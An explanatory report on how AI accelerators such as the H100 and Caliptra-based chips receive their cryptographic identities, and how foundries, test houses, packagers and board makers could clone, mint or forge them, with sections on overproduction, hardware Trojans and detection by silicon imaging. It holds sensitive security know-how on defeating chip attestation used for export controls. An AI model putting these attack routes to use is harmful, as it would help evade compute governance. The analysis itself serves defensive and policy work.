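# Which chip factories, packaging houses, test sites and board makers could clone or forge the identities of AI chips

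## What is a chip identity, and how can one be cloned or forged?

An AI accelerator is a processor for training and running AI models, such as NVIDIA's H100 or Google's TPU. Recent data-centre accelerators leave the factory with an identity, which consists of a secret number inside the chip and a certificate from the maker. A remote computer can use these to check that the chip is genuine and identify which chip it is. Cloud customers can run this check before sending confidential data to a rented processor.

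Governments also have a use for chip identities, because rules that license, count or locate AI chips need a way to tell chips apart remotely. One example is the Chip Security Act, an American bill that Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes as a response to smuggling. The bill was due to enter the Senate's annual defense bill, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), from Senator Banks's office. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that anyone who extracts a chip's private key can make other chips pose as that chip and so fake its location.

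Most of the companies that handle this secret don't have their name on the chip. The designer, such as NVIDIA or AMD, draws the circuit and usually owns no factory. The foundry, such as TSMC in Taiwan, makes the silicon from the designer's layout. An outsourced semiconductor assembly and test company (OSAT) packages and tests the chips. A board maker mounts the packaged chip on a circuit board with its power supply and connectors. A certificate authority (CA) signs the certificates, and NVIDIA does this itself for its own chips. Each firm's government can also give it orders. According to *ZTEE*, an essay on chip supply chains from the blockchain research company Flashbots, up to ten parties may get access to a chip during packaging, testing and the other steps before delivery.

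### How a chip answers a challenge

Suppose accelerator number 4471 is in a data centre in Oslo, and an inspectorate in another country wants to check that it is there.

The identity of chip 4471 starts in its fuses, which are bits that the factory can set once and never reset. Together they hold a long random number called the unique device secret (UDS). In Caliptra, an open design for the identity block inside data-centre chips, the seed for this secret is 512 bits long (CHIPS Alliance, 2024).

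Each time the accelerator starts, its hardware reads the secret UDS and computes a key pair from it. The private key *d*, which is the device identity key, is a very large whole number. The public key is *Q* = *dG*, where *G* is a fixed point on a published elliptic curve and *dG* means *G* added to itself *d* times under the curve's own rule of addition. Computing *Q* from *d* takes a fraction of a second, but nobody knows a practical way to compute *d* from *Q* on an ordinary computer. (Caliptra adds a second signature scheme in case quantum computers make this practical.) The chip signs messages with *d*, and anyone can use *Q* to check the signatures but not to produce them. The same UDS always gives the same key pair, so a thief who has the UDS and knows how the keys are computed also has the private key. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026), which pieced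 together the H100's security system from experiments, patents and driver code, describes a device identity key that the factory instead burns straight into the fuses.

A public key alone could belong to anybody. During manufacture, 4471 therefore outputs a certificate signing request (CSR), a short message that contains *Q*, and factory equipment sends it to the CA. The CA keeps its signing key in a hardware security module (HSM), a tamper-resistant computer, and returns a device certificate, a signed statement that *Q* belongs to a genuine accelerator of this maker. Fuse values and a device certificate are the two things a Caliptra chip must get from the factory before it is fully operational, according to CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Subsystem Provisioning Guide*. The factory normally also adds the chip to its enrollment record, which lists each chip's serial number, public key or both.

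Makers rarely sign every device certificate with the same key, since its loss would discredit every chip they had sold. Instead, a root CA delegates to intermediate CAs, which sign the device certificates or delegate again. For the switch trays that connect its GPUs, NVIDIA (2026) documents a root, an intermediate that it keeps at headquarters, and below it separate provisioning CAs for each manufacturing facility. NVIDIA's *NDIS Platform Root Certificate* publishes the fingerprints of several such intermediates for its Vera Rubin trays. NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* shows a longer chain, with six levels, for BlueField-3, a network processor. The factory writes the fourth certificate into protected memory, and the chip generates the last two itself at every start.

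The verifier, a program on the inspectorate's server, picks a random number *n* and sends it to the accelerator in Oslo. NVIDIA uses 256 bits for this number in its GB200 switch trays. The accelerator computes fingerprints *m* of its firmware and settings, uses its private key to sign *n* and *m* together, and returns the signed report, called an attestation, with its certificates. The verifier follows the certificates up to the root, checks that the maker has revoked none of them, and checks the signature against *Q*. It also compares *m* with the values the maker has published for sound firmware. A recording of yesterday's answer fails because it contains yesterday's *n*.

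A real H100 has one more link, a separate attestation key that the chip derives from its fused secret and measurements of its firmware. The device identity key signs a certificate for this attestation key. The chain that Gu and colleagues extracted has five certificates: attestation, device identity, provisioner, model and root. The last three come from the driver software on the host computer, which an attacker may control, so the verifier discards the root certificate it receives and uses its own copy.

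A pass shows only that something with access to *d* just signed *n*, and that a CA under the maker's root certified *Q* at some point. It doesn't show how many copies of *d* exist or what hardware contains the copy used to sign.

A serial number proves even less. Many dies have an electronic chip ID, or ECID, in their fuses, a readable number that often encodes the production lot, the wafer and the die's position on it. Factories need it for their records. But software can read the number, and anyone who has read it can repeat it, so if the verifier asked chip 4471 only for its ECID, a laptop could give the right answer. The number becomes evidence when it is backed by a secret key, for instance when the chip includes it in the data it signs. *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026), from the Trusted Computing Group, an industry standards body, recommends serial-number checks so that customers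 can confirm they got the physical machine they were promised, but these checks work only if the number is signed.

### Five kinds of false identity

*Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* (Bellemare, 2024) lists six assumptions behind trust in today's secure processors, including that the factory built the chip to the stated design and that nobody in manufacturing learned the chip's secret. An identity can be false in at least five ways, which differ mainly in what the attacker must obtain.

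Chip 4471 is **cloned** when a second device holds its device identity key and answers as 4471. The attacker needs only the chip's secret, because the certificate is public and fits the copy as well as the original. Some makers generate keys outside the chip and then write them in. Flashbots rejects this practice because whoever generates the key can keep a copy. Encrypting the key on its way across the factory gives only partial protection. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, from the Internet standards body IETF, points out that the key must exist unencrypted somewhere, and that the keys protecting it on the way need secure provisioning of their own, which raises the same problem again.

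Alternatively, the chip can generate the secret with its own random number generator, which Caliptra allows. Caliptra also keeps the UDS seed encrypted in the fuses, under a key in the chip's logic that a whole class of chips shares, so someone who reads the fuses under a microscope gets only ciphertext. But CHIPS Alliance tells makers to consider whether the equipment that writes the seed could put the same ciphertext into several chips. Chips of the same class would decrypt it to the same seed and so share one identity, even if nobody had learned the secret. Bellemare prefers deriving keys from tiny physical differences between transistors to storing them, using a circuit called a physical unclonable function (PUF), but concedes that the security limits of PUFs need more study.

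There are two reasons for caution about all of these defences. First, neither the Caliptra threat model nor the one Gu and colleagues give for the H100 covers an attacker who opens the package and probes the silicon. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* assumes such attackers, states with the chips in hand and billions to spend, and calls it unclear how well the H100's key is secured. Second, some defences protect against a dishonest factory but not a dishonest buyer. Caliptra lets a buyer add fresh randomness to a new chip so that a thief who stole the UDS in the factory cannot derive the key the buyer registers, but this does not help a regulator if the buyer wants the clone.

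**Minting an identity without a chip.** An attacker can mint an identity without an accelerator by generating a key pair on an ordinary computer and obtaining a valid certificate for the public key. To get the certificate, the attacker needs either the CA's signing key or a way to submit a request that the CA will sign. In a factory, the request is probably the easier target because it passes through test equipment and network links before it reaches the HSM. CHIPS Alliance acknowledges that with Caliptra 1.0 alone, an adversary on this path could submit their own request and impersonate a chip. Version 2.0, from July 2025, adds integrity protection for the request. According to the IETF document, public keys in general need an unbroken chain of custody, even though they don't need to be secret.

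Minting also scales better than cloning, because every minted identity is new, while two copies of 4471 may be exposed by turning up in two places at once. A verifier that checks only certificates cannot detect a minted identity, but one that also looks for *Q* in the enrollment record can, unless the attacker can add an entry to that record.

**A predictable key.** Even if nobody copied the secret of 4471 and the CA certified the right chip, the identity still fails if the random number behind it was predictable. Whoever weakened the generator can list the secrets it might have produced, compute the public key for each, and look for *Q*, which anyone can read in the certificate. For a sound 512-bit seed, the list has 2<sup>512</sup> entries, far too many to search. If a hidden change leaves only 40 unpredictable bits, it has 2<sup>40</sup>, about 1.1 trillion, and a few racks of servers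 could work through it. To make a clone this way, the attacker needs access to the design, both to alter the generator and to know how the chip turns a secret into a key, but never has to touch the finished chip. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) lists secure key generation among the problems to expect wherever one party to an agreement cannot trust the design and manufacture of the hardware.

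**A genuine part on other hardware.** An attacker who has the physical part that holds the key can move it to other hardware without breaking any cryptography. The key, the certificate and the entry in the records are all real, but they are attached to the wrong hardware. This is easiest to picture when the identity sits in a separate component. In the GB200 switch trays, NVIDIA pairs the switch chips and several other components with an external root of trust, a small security chip that holds the key and signs for the component it is paired with. The H100's key is inside the GPU, so an attacker would have to move much more. Even so, an accelerator is usually several pieces of silicon in one package, with compute and memory dies on a connecting layer called an interposer. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) warns that an attacker who cannot breach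 the chip itself may find weaknesses where these pieces join, and use them to take the package apart and reassemble it.

**A chip can be missing from the records** if a foundry runs more wafers than the designer ordered, or if a test house reports working chips as scrap. The silicon is genuine and may even have a valid certificate. The attacker must control the records, or at least which chips reach them. *Security Enclave Architecture for Heterogeneous Security Primitives for Supply-Chain Attacks* (2025) proposes to register each chip in a ledger at its first start, using PUF responses from its circuit blocks, and to refuse any later attempt to register the same chip. This does not catch a chip that never reaches the registration station, and its owner can avoid any challenge by keeping it out of declared data centres. Finding such a chip requires counting the silicon as it comes off the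 production line. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* considers such a count feasible for new chips, since fewer than 20 facilities fabricate the most advanced ones.

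## Who handles an AI chip's identity between the mask and the finished server?

An AI chip has no identity of its own when the foundry finishes it. Its circuits match those of every other chip of the same design, and its fuses are blank. A company later in production has to give it a secret and a serial number, and the designer chooses which company does this and when. CHIPS Alliance and Intel have each published a detailed manufacturing flow, and the two flows put the secret into the chip at different points.

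### From the layout to the server

The designer's work ends with a layout file, which gives the exact shapes in every layer of the chip. Other firms usually supply parts of it as licensed, ready-made circuit blocks. The file determines the patterns on the masks, the plates through which light prints each layer onto a silicon wafer. One set of masks prints identical chips, so the masks can't give chip 4471 a secret of its own, but they do contain values shared by every chip of that design. In Caliptra, these include the start-up code, the key that encrypts the secret seeds in the fuses, and the raw unlock token, a password that opens a new chip for testing.

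Fabrication takes months and yields wafers with a few dozen large dies on each. At wafer sort, automatic test equipment (the tester) touches each die with fine probes, switches it on, adjusts its analog circuits and records whether it works. The foundry may do this itself or leave it to an OSAT. Wafer sort is normally the first chance to write to the fuses. OpenTitan's *Device Provisioning*, the manufacturing plan for an open-source security chip, calls for writing a device identifier and a set of unlock tokens at this stage, which reach each die unencrypted.

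The packaging house cuts the wafer into dies, picks out the working ones and mounts them with their memory on an interposer. It writes no identity data in any of these published flows. OpenTitan's dies are locked when they travel to the next test site, so anyone who holds them on the way needs a token to use the test functions.

Packaging ruins some chips, so the finished package goes into a socket for a final test. Burn-in then runs chips hot and at raised voltage so that weak ones fail before they reach customers. In system-level test, the chip runs real software on a board much like the real product. Companies vary the order of these steps and sometimes skip burn-in. Neither Intel nor OpenTitan describes an identity step at burn-in or system-level test, but by then the chip may already hold its secret, and the operator has it powered up for a long time.

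The board maker solders the package onto a circuit board, which can carry other chips with their own identities. Some H100 boards have a separate Microchip controller that checks the GPU's firmware before the GPU starts, according to an NVIDIA engineer's forum post that Gu and colleagues cite. In its switch trays, NVIDIA gives every such external root of trust a certificate under an NVIDIA root and does not support certificates from other makers. The trays also contain a trusted platform module (TPM), a standard security chip. NVIDIA certifies the TPM key that signs attestations, and the TPM's manufacturer certifies another key that proves ownership of the module.

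Firmware goes in at several points. OpenTitan loads its factory software at package test, and the calculation of the chip's identity includes a fingerprint of part of that software. If that part doesn't match the fingerprint, the chip derives a key that doesn't fit its certificate. The H100 gets some of its firmware much later, from the host computer's driver when the GPU starts. Changing that firmware affects the H100's attestation key but not the device identity key in its fuses.

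The buyer can also add to a chip's identity after shipment. In an Open Compute Project draft, engineers from AMD, NVIDIA, Google and Broadcom describe how a data-centre operator can check a new device against the maker's certificate once, on arrival, and then issue its own certificate. The operator can then still trust its existing machines if somebody later steals the maker's signing key. Neither this certificate nor the randomness that a buyer can add to a Caliptra chip helps an inspectorate that distrusts the operator. A chip sent back for repair passes through test equipment again with its secret inside.

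The foundry counts wafers, the packaging house counts packages and the board maker counts boards, so somebody has to join their records before anyone can trace a server back to one die on one wafer. Semiconductor Engineering's *Infusing Trust Into The Supply Chain* quotes Tom Katsioulas of Archon Design Solutions, who wants every hand-off to produce a signed certificate that refers to the previous one. The foundry would issue certificates for wafers under the chip designer's authority. This system would make gaps in the records easier to find, but it would also give more companies the power to sign certificates.

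### Caliptra from Raw to Prod

A Caliptra chip records in its fuses which stage of manufacturing it has reached. A circuit called the lifecycle controller reads this state and controls, among other things, which debug ports work. *Provisioning Flows for Caliptra Subsystem*, by Trippel, Munjal and other engineers at Google and Microsoft, describes the state as a 48-byte counter that can only go up. The design comes from OpenTitan. The main states are Raw, TestUnlocked, Manuf and Prod, and a chip that has left one of them can't return to it.

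Suppose 4471 is a Caliptra chip. It starts in the Raw state, with every fuse at zero and almost every function disabled. The tester connects through JTAG, a standard test port, and moves the chip to the TestUnlocked0 state.

After a first round of electrical tests, the tester programs some fuses with the vendor's test data, a token that permits debugging during manufacture, and the lifecycle tokens. The reference fuse map published by CHIPS Alliance lists eleven lifecycle tokens of 128 bits each. Seven reopen a chip that was locked between rounds of testing, and the other four let it enter the manufacturing, production, final production, and returned-part states. Whoever runs this early test may therefore handle the passwords for all the later stages, unless the designer supplies them in a protected form.

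After more electrical tests, the tester moves the chip to Manuf. There it writes most of the data that distinguishes 4471 from its neighbours on the wafer, along with settings they share. The tester writes hashes (short fingerprints) of the public keys that the chip will use to check its firmware, a process called secure boot. The fuse map has room for sixteen vendor hashes and one owner hash. The tester also writes the details for the certificate request, including a 128-bit field for the CHIPS Alliance firmware's "Manufacturer Serial Number". The chip doesn't generate its own serial number, so the request repeats whatever number the factory wrote.

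The factory programs the UDS into the chip during the same state. If the chip generates its own seed, the tester sets a request bit and restarts the chip. The start-up code confirms that the chip is in manufacturing, takes the seed from the internal random number generator and passes it to the fuse controller, as CHIPS Alliance describes. The factory's equipment then burns the seed into the fuses. If an HSM or other outside source produces the seed, the tester has to deliver it, and so handles a secret it doesn't need access to when the chip generates the seed. Either way, the factory can then lock these fuses so that nobody can overwrite the UDS, although a decommissioned chip can erase it.

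The CSR first leaves the chip at this stage, when the tester asks for it. The chip derives its key pair from the UDS and outputs the CSR with a keyed checksum. The tester forwards both to the HSM, which verifies the checksum and signs the certificate. Caliptra needs two signatures, one of 96 bytes for the elliptic-curve key and one of 4,627 bytes for the quantum-resistant key. The chip can rebuild the rest of the certificate at each start from the details in its fuses, so mainly the signatures need to be stored. The tester may write the finished certificate to memory elsewhere on the device. The tester then moves chip 4471 to Prod, or to ProdEnd, which permits less debugging.

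This sequence is advice to chipmakers, not a condition for using the Caliptra name. CHIPS Alliance says the HSM should be on an isolated manufacturing network, but its guide doesn't cover the security of the provisioning equipment. A factory could therefore follow every step in order on a poorly secured tester.

### Intel's four stages

In September 2025, Chowdhury, Chaudhari and colleagues at Intel published a flow for chips that an OSAT tests and finishes. It separates the steps that need the chip from the steps that need a signing key.

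The chip first gets its keys at die sort, Intel's name for wafer sort. It can derive its key from a PUF or from a seed produced by its own random number generator. Alternatively, Intel's key generation facility makes the key pair in advance and the factory injects it. Chowdhury and colleagues recommend PUFs as one of the most effective options and describe advance generation as cheap and flexible. Equipment at the OSAT then reads the public key from the die and records it in a manifest with data such as the die's unique identifier. The manifest is signed with a trusted key and sent by secure file transfer or through a cloud service.

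A separate certificate generation facility receives the manifest, writes a CSR for each public key and sends it to a CA. The CA can be Intel's own, which keeps its keys in HSMs at a site without network connections, or one that the customer provides. The certificates go back to the OSAT. In the third stage, the OSAT or the board factory writes them into the devices by burning fuses or programming flash memory. In the last stage, the chip becomes a finished good and the factory physically disables access to the certificate storage.

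Intel's engineers argue that writing certificates at a third party's factory creates no extra risk of exposure, since certificates contain no manufacturing secrets. That is true of certificates, but the private key can be at risk earlier, at die sort, depending on the method used. With a PUF or an internal generator, the OSAT should see only the public key. With injection, the private key has to travel from Intel's facility into the die, and Chowdhury and colleagues don't describe how they protect it on that last stretch.

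Intel's flow also differs from Caliptra's in that an office writes the CSR afterwards from a list of public keys, whereas a Caliptra chip builds its own. Much of the evidence that each public key came from a real die is therefore the list's signature. Chowdhury and colleagues call the signing key "pre-trusted" but don't name its holder. If the OSAT's equipment holds the key, the OSAT is vouching for its own list.

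Early certification also leaves valid certificates for chips that never ship. If 1,000 dies pass die sort and get certificates, and 40 of them then fail in packaging or class test (Intel's term for the test of the packaged part), those 40 certificates are still valid. If the keys came from PUFs, only the scrapped dies could use them, but if Intel injected the keys, anyone with a surviving copy of one could answer a verifier without any chip. The certificate facility can revoke certificates, but the published flow doesn't connect revocation to failed dies.

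### The designer chooses the stage

CHIPS Alliance writes its guide as if one tester did every step at final test, but it lets the designer place the steps at any manufacturing stage. A designer could have the foundry write the lifecycle tokens at wafer sort and an OSAT write the UDS after packaging. The foundry could also do every step, or the OSAT could send tested chips to the designer's own secure site to have their secrets written.

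The choice of when to provision the UDS matters because nobody can copy a secret before it exists. If chip 4471 gets its UDS at final test, the packaging house handles a chip with no UDS to steal. If it gets the UDS at wafer sort, the chip carries the secret through packaging, final test and every later step. But late provisioning prolongs the period when the factory can identify a chip only by its ECID or its place in a tray. An attacker who swaps chips during that period gets a genuine certificate for the substitute.

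Splitting the work between companies helps only if they don't collude. Under OpenTitan's plan, neither the foundry nor the packaging and test company (OSAT) is entrusted with device secrets or signing keys. The only trusted component besides the chip is a hardware security module on the test floor. The plan assumes that the foundry and the OSAT don't collude to defeat the check that a request comes from a real chip. TSMC also sells packaging and testing, so for some customers one company could be both foundry and OSAT.

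Ownership of the finished chips changes the arrangement again. Trippel and colleagues set out three cases:

- A company builds chips for its own use. It writes the UDS, collects the CSRs and manages the provisioning equipment. It can have the certificates signed straight away, or keep the CSRs in a secure database and sign later.
- A vendor builds chips for one particular owner. The vendor writes the UDS and sends the CSRs securely to the owner, who signs them when the chips arrive. The chips travel with a secret but no certificate.
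- A vendor sells on the open market. It writes the UDS, signs with its own CA and ships the chips complete, except for any randomness that the buyer adds.

If a chip ships without a certificate, the owner's CA signs one for it, so an attacker gains nothing by stealing the vendor's CA key. But the owner still gets the list of CSRs from the vendor. An extra request in that list would look like one more chip unless the owner checks the list against the delivered hardware.

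### What NVIDIA, AMD and Google have made public

NVIDIA has published little about how each H100 gets its identity key. Nertney (2023), in *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100*, writes that the public half of each GPU's fused key is retained and that "all copies" of the private half are destroyed during manufacturing. The word "copies" suggests that the private half existed outside the chip, at least briefly, which would fit a key injected from outside better than one the chip generates itself. Nertney doesn't say which company or machine held the copies, or how anyone checks that they were destroyed.

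Every H100 also contains a readable identifier, which a verifier can use to fetch the GPU's certificate from NVIDIA's online Device Identity Service. So NVIDIA keeps a central record that links chips to certificates. The white paper doesn't make clear who supplies the entries, or at which step.

In the later Blackwell GPUs, the factory fuses in a private signing key that is never exposed to software, firmware or the host computer, according to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*. This protects the key once it is in the fuses, but does not cover the equipment that put it there.

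NVIDIA documents its networking products more fully. The ConnectX-9 network chip, like BlueField-3, gets its fourth certificate at the factory, while NVIDIA builds the first three into the device's software image. As the previous section described, the switch trays have provisioning CAs for each factory. The H100's certificate chain also has a "provisioner" level just above the device, which may reflect a similar arrangement, but this is a guess based only on the name. Gu and colleagues list the lack of public specifications as one of their main obstacles.

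*Secure provisioning of semiconductor chips in untrusted manufacturing factories* (Huang, Chou and Woo, 2019), an NVIDIA patent, describes a method in which each chip is made with a set of secret keys in its start-up memory. The chip designer gives each equipment maker one of these keys. The factory receives only an encrypted provisioning program, which the chip decrypts and runs by itself, so the factory never needs the key. The patent is not evidence that any AI accelerator works this way. The method would also leave the foundry in a stronger position than the factory, because the keys are part of the design the foundry prints.

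It is harder to tell which provisioning flow AMD and Google use. Their engineers work on the open standards, but Trippel and colleagues describe their flows as independent of any vendor and name no product, so we can't assume the slides show the real flow of an AMD Instinct GPU or a Google TPU. Google resembles the company that provisions for itself, because it designs TPUs largely for its own data centres, while AMD sells to many buyers, like the open-market vendor. We can't tell from these resemblances which OSAT writes the fuses, or whether the secret comes from the chip or from an HSM.

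In the Caliptra, Intel and OpenTitan flows, the parties have the following access when everyone does their job honestly. One company may fill several roles.

| Party | Can read | Can write | Records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designer | The whole layout, and any device secrets it generates for injection | The design, the firmware and the rules for later steps | Usually the main enrollment record |
| Foundry | The layout, with the values that all chips of a design share | The circuits, but no fuses unless it also runs wafer sort | Lots, wafers and quantities |
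| Wafer-sort operator | Test results and unprotected tokens; public keys in Intel's flow; injected keys if they arrive unencrypted | Identifiers and lifecycle tokens; device keys in Intel's flow | Which dies passed; the manifest in Intel's flow |
| Packaging house | Wafer maps and markings, but little else while dies are locked | No fuses, but it decides which dies share a package | Which dies went into which package |
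| Final-test operator | CSRs and public keys; the UDS if it comes from outside unencrypted | UDS, secure-boot hashes, serial number and final state in Caliptra; certificates in both flows | Test results, and which CSR came from which chip |
| Burn-in and system-level test operators | Whatever the chip outputs in its current state | No identity data in the published flows | Failures |
| Certificate authority | Public keys and serial numbers | Certificates | Certificates issued and revoked |
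| Board maker | Certificates and serial numbers | Board firmware; certificates if Intel's customer leaves them until this step | Which chip is on which board |
| Buyer | Certificates and attestations | Added randomness in Caliptra; its own certificates | Its own inventory |

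## What can a foundry read or change through the masks?

A foundry needs the complete layout to make a chip, so the designer can't hide any part of the layout from the foundry. The foundry can work back from the shapes in the layout to the netlist, the list of logic gates and the wires that join them. *Logic Locking for Secure Outsourced Chip Fabrication* (El Massad, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) treats this as an ordinary ability of any foundry. The foundry can also read the start-up code, because the masks print it into read-only memory as a fixed pattern. It can read a constant, such as a key that all chips share, because the constant is a row of wires, each tied to a high or a low voltage.

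A foundry learns little from Caliptra's start-up code, which CHIPS Alliance publishes, so the shared keys matter more. According to CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Integration Specification*, the chip designer sets two of these keys just before handing over the layout, through an engineering change order (ECO), a small late edit to a finished design. This can keep the keys from most of the designer's staff, but the foundry receives the edited layout.

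A foundry can read from the masks the 256-bit obfuscation key that protects the unique device secret (UDS) seed in the fuses. The key alone doesn't reveal any chip's secret, but a foundry that found a way to read a chip's fuses could use it to decrypt that chip's seed. CHIPS Alliance prefers that designers derive the key from a physically unclonable function (PUF), so that it differs from chip to chip and doesn't appear in the layout.

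The other is the 512-bit key used to compute the checksum on each CSR. Anyone who holds it can generate a key pair on a laptop and write a request with a correct checksum. The foundry would still have to get that request to the HSM, but the checksum would not catch the substitution it is meant to stop. The integration specification mentions no PUF alternative for this key.

The main specification, CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra*, tells designers to treat any secret key built into the circuits as having low value, falling to zero within "a number of quarters", because an attacker can take one chip apart to read the key and nobody will raise an alarm over one lost chip. A foundry can read the key from the masks without taking a chip apart.

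### The Raw Unlock Token

The Raw Unlock Token, which opens a new Caliptra chip for testing, is the same for every chip of the design. The netlist contains only a hash of the token, which the chip compares with the hash of whatever the tester enters. Caliptra takes this circuit from OpenTitan, where the token has 128 bits. According to OpenTitan's *Theory of Operation*, a chip allows at most 24 state changes and attempts in total. A foundry can avoid that limit by testing guesses against the hash on its own computers. But if the designer chose the token at random, trying every possible token at a trillion guesses a second would take about 10<sup>19</sup> years.

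The hash alone is enough to unlock the chip temporarily and run code for early fuse tests and calibration. The chip returns to the Raw state at the next reset. A permanent unlock requires the token itself, which the designer has to give to whoever runs wafer sort, and that may well be the foundry.

If the foundry has the token, it can unlock chip 4471 on the wafer, but the chip has no UDS to steal yet, and nothing in the layout determines the value it will get. By the time the chip gets a UDS, it has left the Raw state and the token no longer works on it. To learn the chip's identity key, the foundry needs something from that particular chip.

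### Extra wafers

The token is more useful on chips that the designer doesn't know about. If the designer orders 1,000 wafers and the foundry runs 1,010, the extra ten hold several hundred dies with the same circuits as chip 4471. El Massad and colleagues list the sale of such copies as a risk of outsourced fabrication.

These dies start with no identity, but under Caliptra's flow the foundry could get surprisingly far towards giving them one. With the token it can open a die, write lifecycle tokens of its own choosing and move the die to Manuf. The die then generates its own UDS and outputs a correct certificate request, checksum included, because the key for the checksum is in its circuits. (A foundry without the token could print a different hash on the extra wafers, one for which it knows the token, at the cost of at least one new mask.)

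The foundry can't produce the CA's signature, because nothing in the layout helps it compute one. Somebody therefore has to slip an extra certificate request in among the legitimate ones, and the CA has to sign more certificates than the designer has chips. Where verifiers check the enrollment record, the foundry needs an entry there too. It also needs somebody to package the die with its memory, unless it does its own packaging.

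The extra die could instead take on the identity of 4471, whose certificate already exists. If the class shares one obfuscation key, copying 4471's encrypted seed into the extra die would be enough. The clone would be genuine silicon, so it would perform like the real accelerator and be harder to expose than a clone on a laptop. The foundry would have to get the seed from 4471's fuses or from the equipment that handled it. The CHIPS Alliance hardware specification allows only the Caliptra core to program the UDS fuses, which should hinder a plain copy, but the main specification also lets an outside source push a seed into the fuse controller.

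Logic locking is a proposed defence against overproduction. The designer adds gates controlled by secret key bits, so that the chip works only after the designer loads the right key. For example, an XOR gate inverts its signal when the key bit is 1 and passes it unchanged when the bit is 0. A foundry that sees the gate shouldn't be able to tell whether the original circuit had an inverter there or a plain wire. Roy and colleagues introduced the idea in a scheme called EPIC, which adds a key unique to each chip, so the foundry would need the designer's help to activate each extra die. But Caliptra's token opens any number of dies once somebody has disclosed it.

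Locking has resisted attack poorly. Earlier work had recovered keys of up to 128 bits by observing the inputs and outputs of an activated chip. El Massad and colleagues recovered a significant fraction of the key bits on eight large benchmark circuits without an activated chip. Their attack relied on the way design software simplifies circuits. A wrong key usually implies a function for which the software would have produced a visibly different set of gates, so they searched for the key whose circuit looked most like the locked one. Their own scheme, Meerkat, locks the function before the software turns it into gates, and they prove that the resulting netlist reveals nothing about the key. If such a scheme worked, it would do more than withholding a certificate does, since an accelerator without a certificate may still be able to train models.

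### Adding a circuit that leaks or replaces the key

The foundry could also change the designer's layout to add a hardware Trojan. Most Trojans have a trigger, which activates under some rare condition, and a payload, which does the harm. *An Extensible Framework for Quantifying the Coverage of Defenses Against Untrusted Foundries* (Trippel, Shin and colleagues, 2019) divides insertion into three tasks: finding room for the extra transistors, connecting the payload to a wire that matters, and connecting the trigger to the payload. The foundry usually has about three months to do this, and it can't enlarge the die because the customer would notice.

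In a Caliptra chip, the wires that carry the identity secrets are in the identity block. The hardware clears the decrypted UDS as soon as it has derived the identity key, and keeps the private key in a vault that software can't read. The vault doesn't stop a Trojan built into the hardware. To leak the key, the Trojan would have to copy the secret at start-up and send it out of the chip, for example through a port or in a message that the chip sends anyway. The foundry gains nothing until an accomplice collects the secret, which requires access to 4471 or to what it transmits.

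To override the key, the Trojan would replace the UDS with a value the foundry knows. If it did this from the first start, the chip would request a certificate for the known key, and the CA would sign it without knowing about the substitution. But if every chip got the same value, they would all have the same public key, and a CA that compares its requests would notice by the second chip. The Trojan would therefore have to give each chip a different value that the foundry could still predict, which comes close to sabotaging the random number generator. If the Trojan replaced the UDS only after enrollment, the chip's key wouldn't match its certificate unless the new value was the secret of another certified chip.

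Trippel and colleagues examined more than 60 layouts with existing defences and found that some still left thousands of ways to insert such a Trojan. They looked only at empty space because they thought an attacker would find it extremely challenging to move existing circuits aside. Knechtel, Eslami and colleagues tested that assumption in a contest and rejected it, as they reported in 2025 in *Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs*.

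The contest used layouts of six encryption and hashing circuits for a 7-nanometre process. Four teams with 23 designers in total hardened the layouts by shrinking the outlines, filling gaps with extra components and shifting cells to break up the remaining free space. Three attackers then tried to insert 36 different Trojans, some of which leaked or altered the contents of key registers, much as an attack on an identity key would. The attackers used the same kind of engineering change order (ECO) software that designers use for late corrections, and removed unnecessary components to make room.

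No team blocked every way to insert a Trojan. On a cipher circuit called CAST, the winning team left no run of 20 or more adjoining free sites, but the attackers still inserted a leaking Trojan without breaking any manufacturing design rule. Against the three best teams' layouts, only 1 of 108 combinations of Trojan and team had no violations at all. Better techniques after the contest raised the number to 18, and Knechtel and colleagues estimate that with manual repairs 84% could reach zero violations. Each automated attempt took tens of minutes, and the Trojans increased the number of cells (the small standard blocks of logic that make up a chip) by less than 0.5%.

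These results show that a full layout is a weak defence, but not that a foundry could get a Trojan into a finished accelerator unnoticed. The contest used an academic model of a 7-nanometre process, and nobody made the chips. The attackers received a list of the sensitive registers and didn't have to design Trojans that would survive later testing. A real foundry would have to find the registers itself. That is probably easier in Caliptra, where it can compare the netlist with published source code, than in NVIDIA's closed design.

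### Comparing the chip with the layout

Production tests are designed to find defects, and a hardware Trojan, a malicious circuit added to the chip, will usually pass them if it activates only on a rare trigger. A designer can also measure power and timing, but at advanced nodes the normal variation between chips can hide a small Trojan. If the suspect foundry also made the reference chip used for comparison, the designer can't be sure that chip is clean. The most direct check is to photograph the silicon and compare the images with the layout file.

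Puschner, Kison and colleagues (2023), in *Red Team vs. Blue Team*, tried this on four chips from older processes. To simulate Trojans, one group made ten small changes to each chip's layout file so that it no longer matched the silicon, changing 40 of about 3.41 million cells in total. The other group had to find the differences. They milled away the package, etched off the silicon from the back and imaged the lowest layer, where the cells are, with an electron microscope. Their software looked for electrical contacts where the layout had only filler, which would indicate an added cell. It also compared each working cell with a reference image of its type to catch changes such as a NAND gate replaced by a NOR gate.

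| Process | Cells | Area imaged | Added cells found | Replaced cells found | False alarms (added / replaced) | Microscope time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 2.09 mm² | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 0 / 136 | about 34 hours |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 1.85 mm² | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 0 / 6 | about 23 hours |
| 40 nm | 917,819 | 1.05 mm² | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 4 / 11 | about 53 hours |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 0.96 mm² | 4 of 4 | 3 of 6 | 17 / 343 | about 36 hours |

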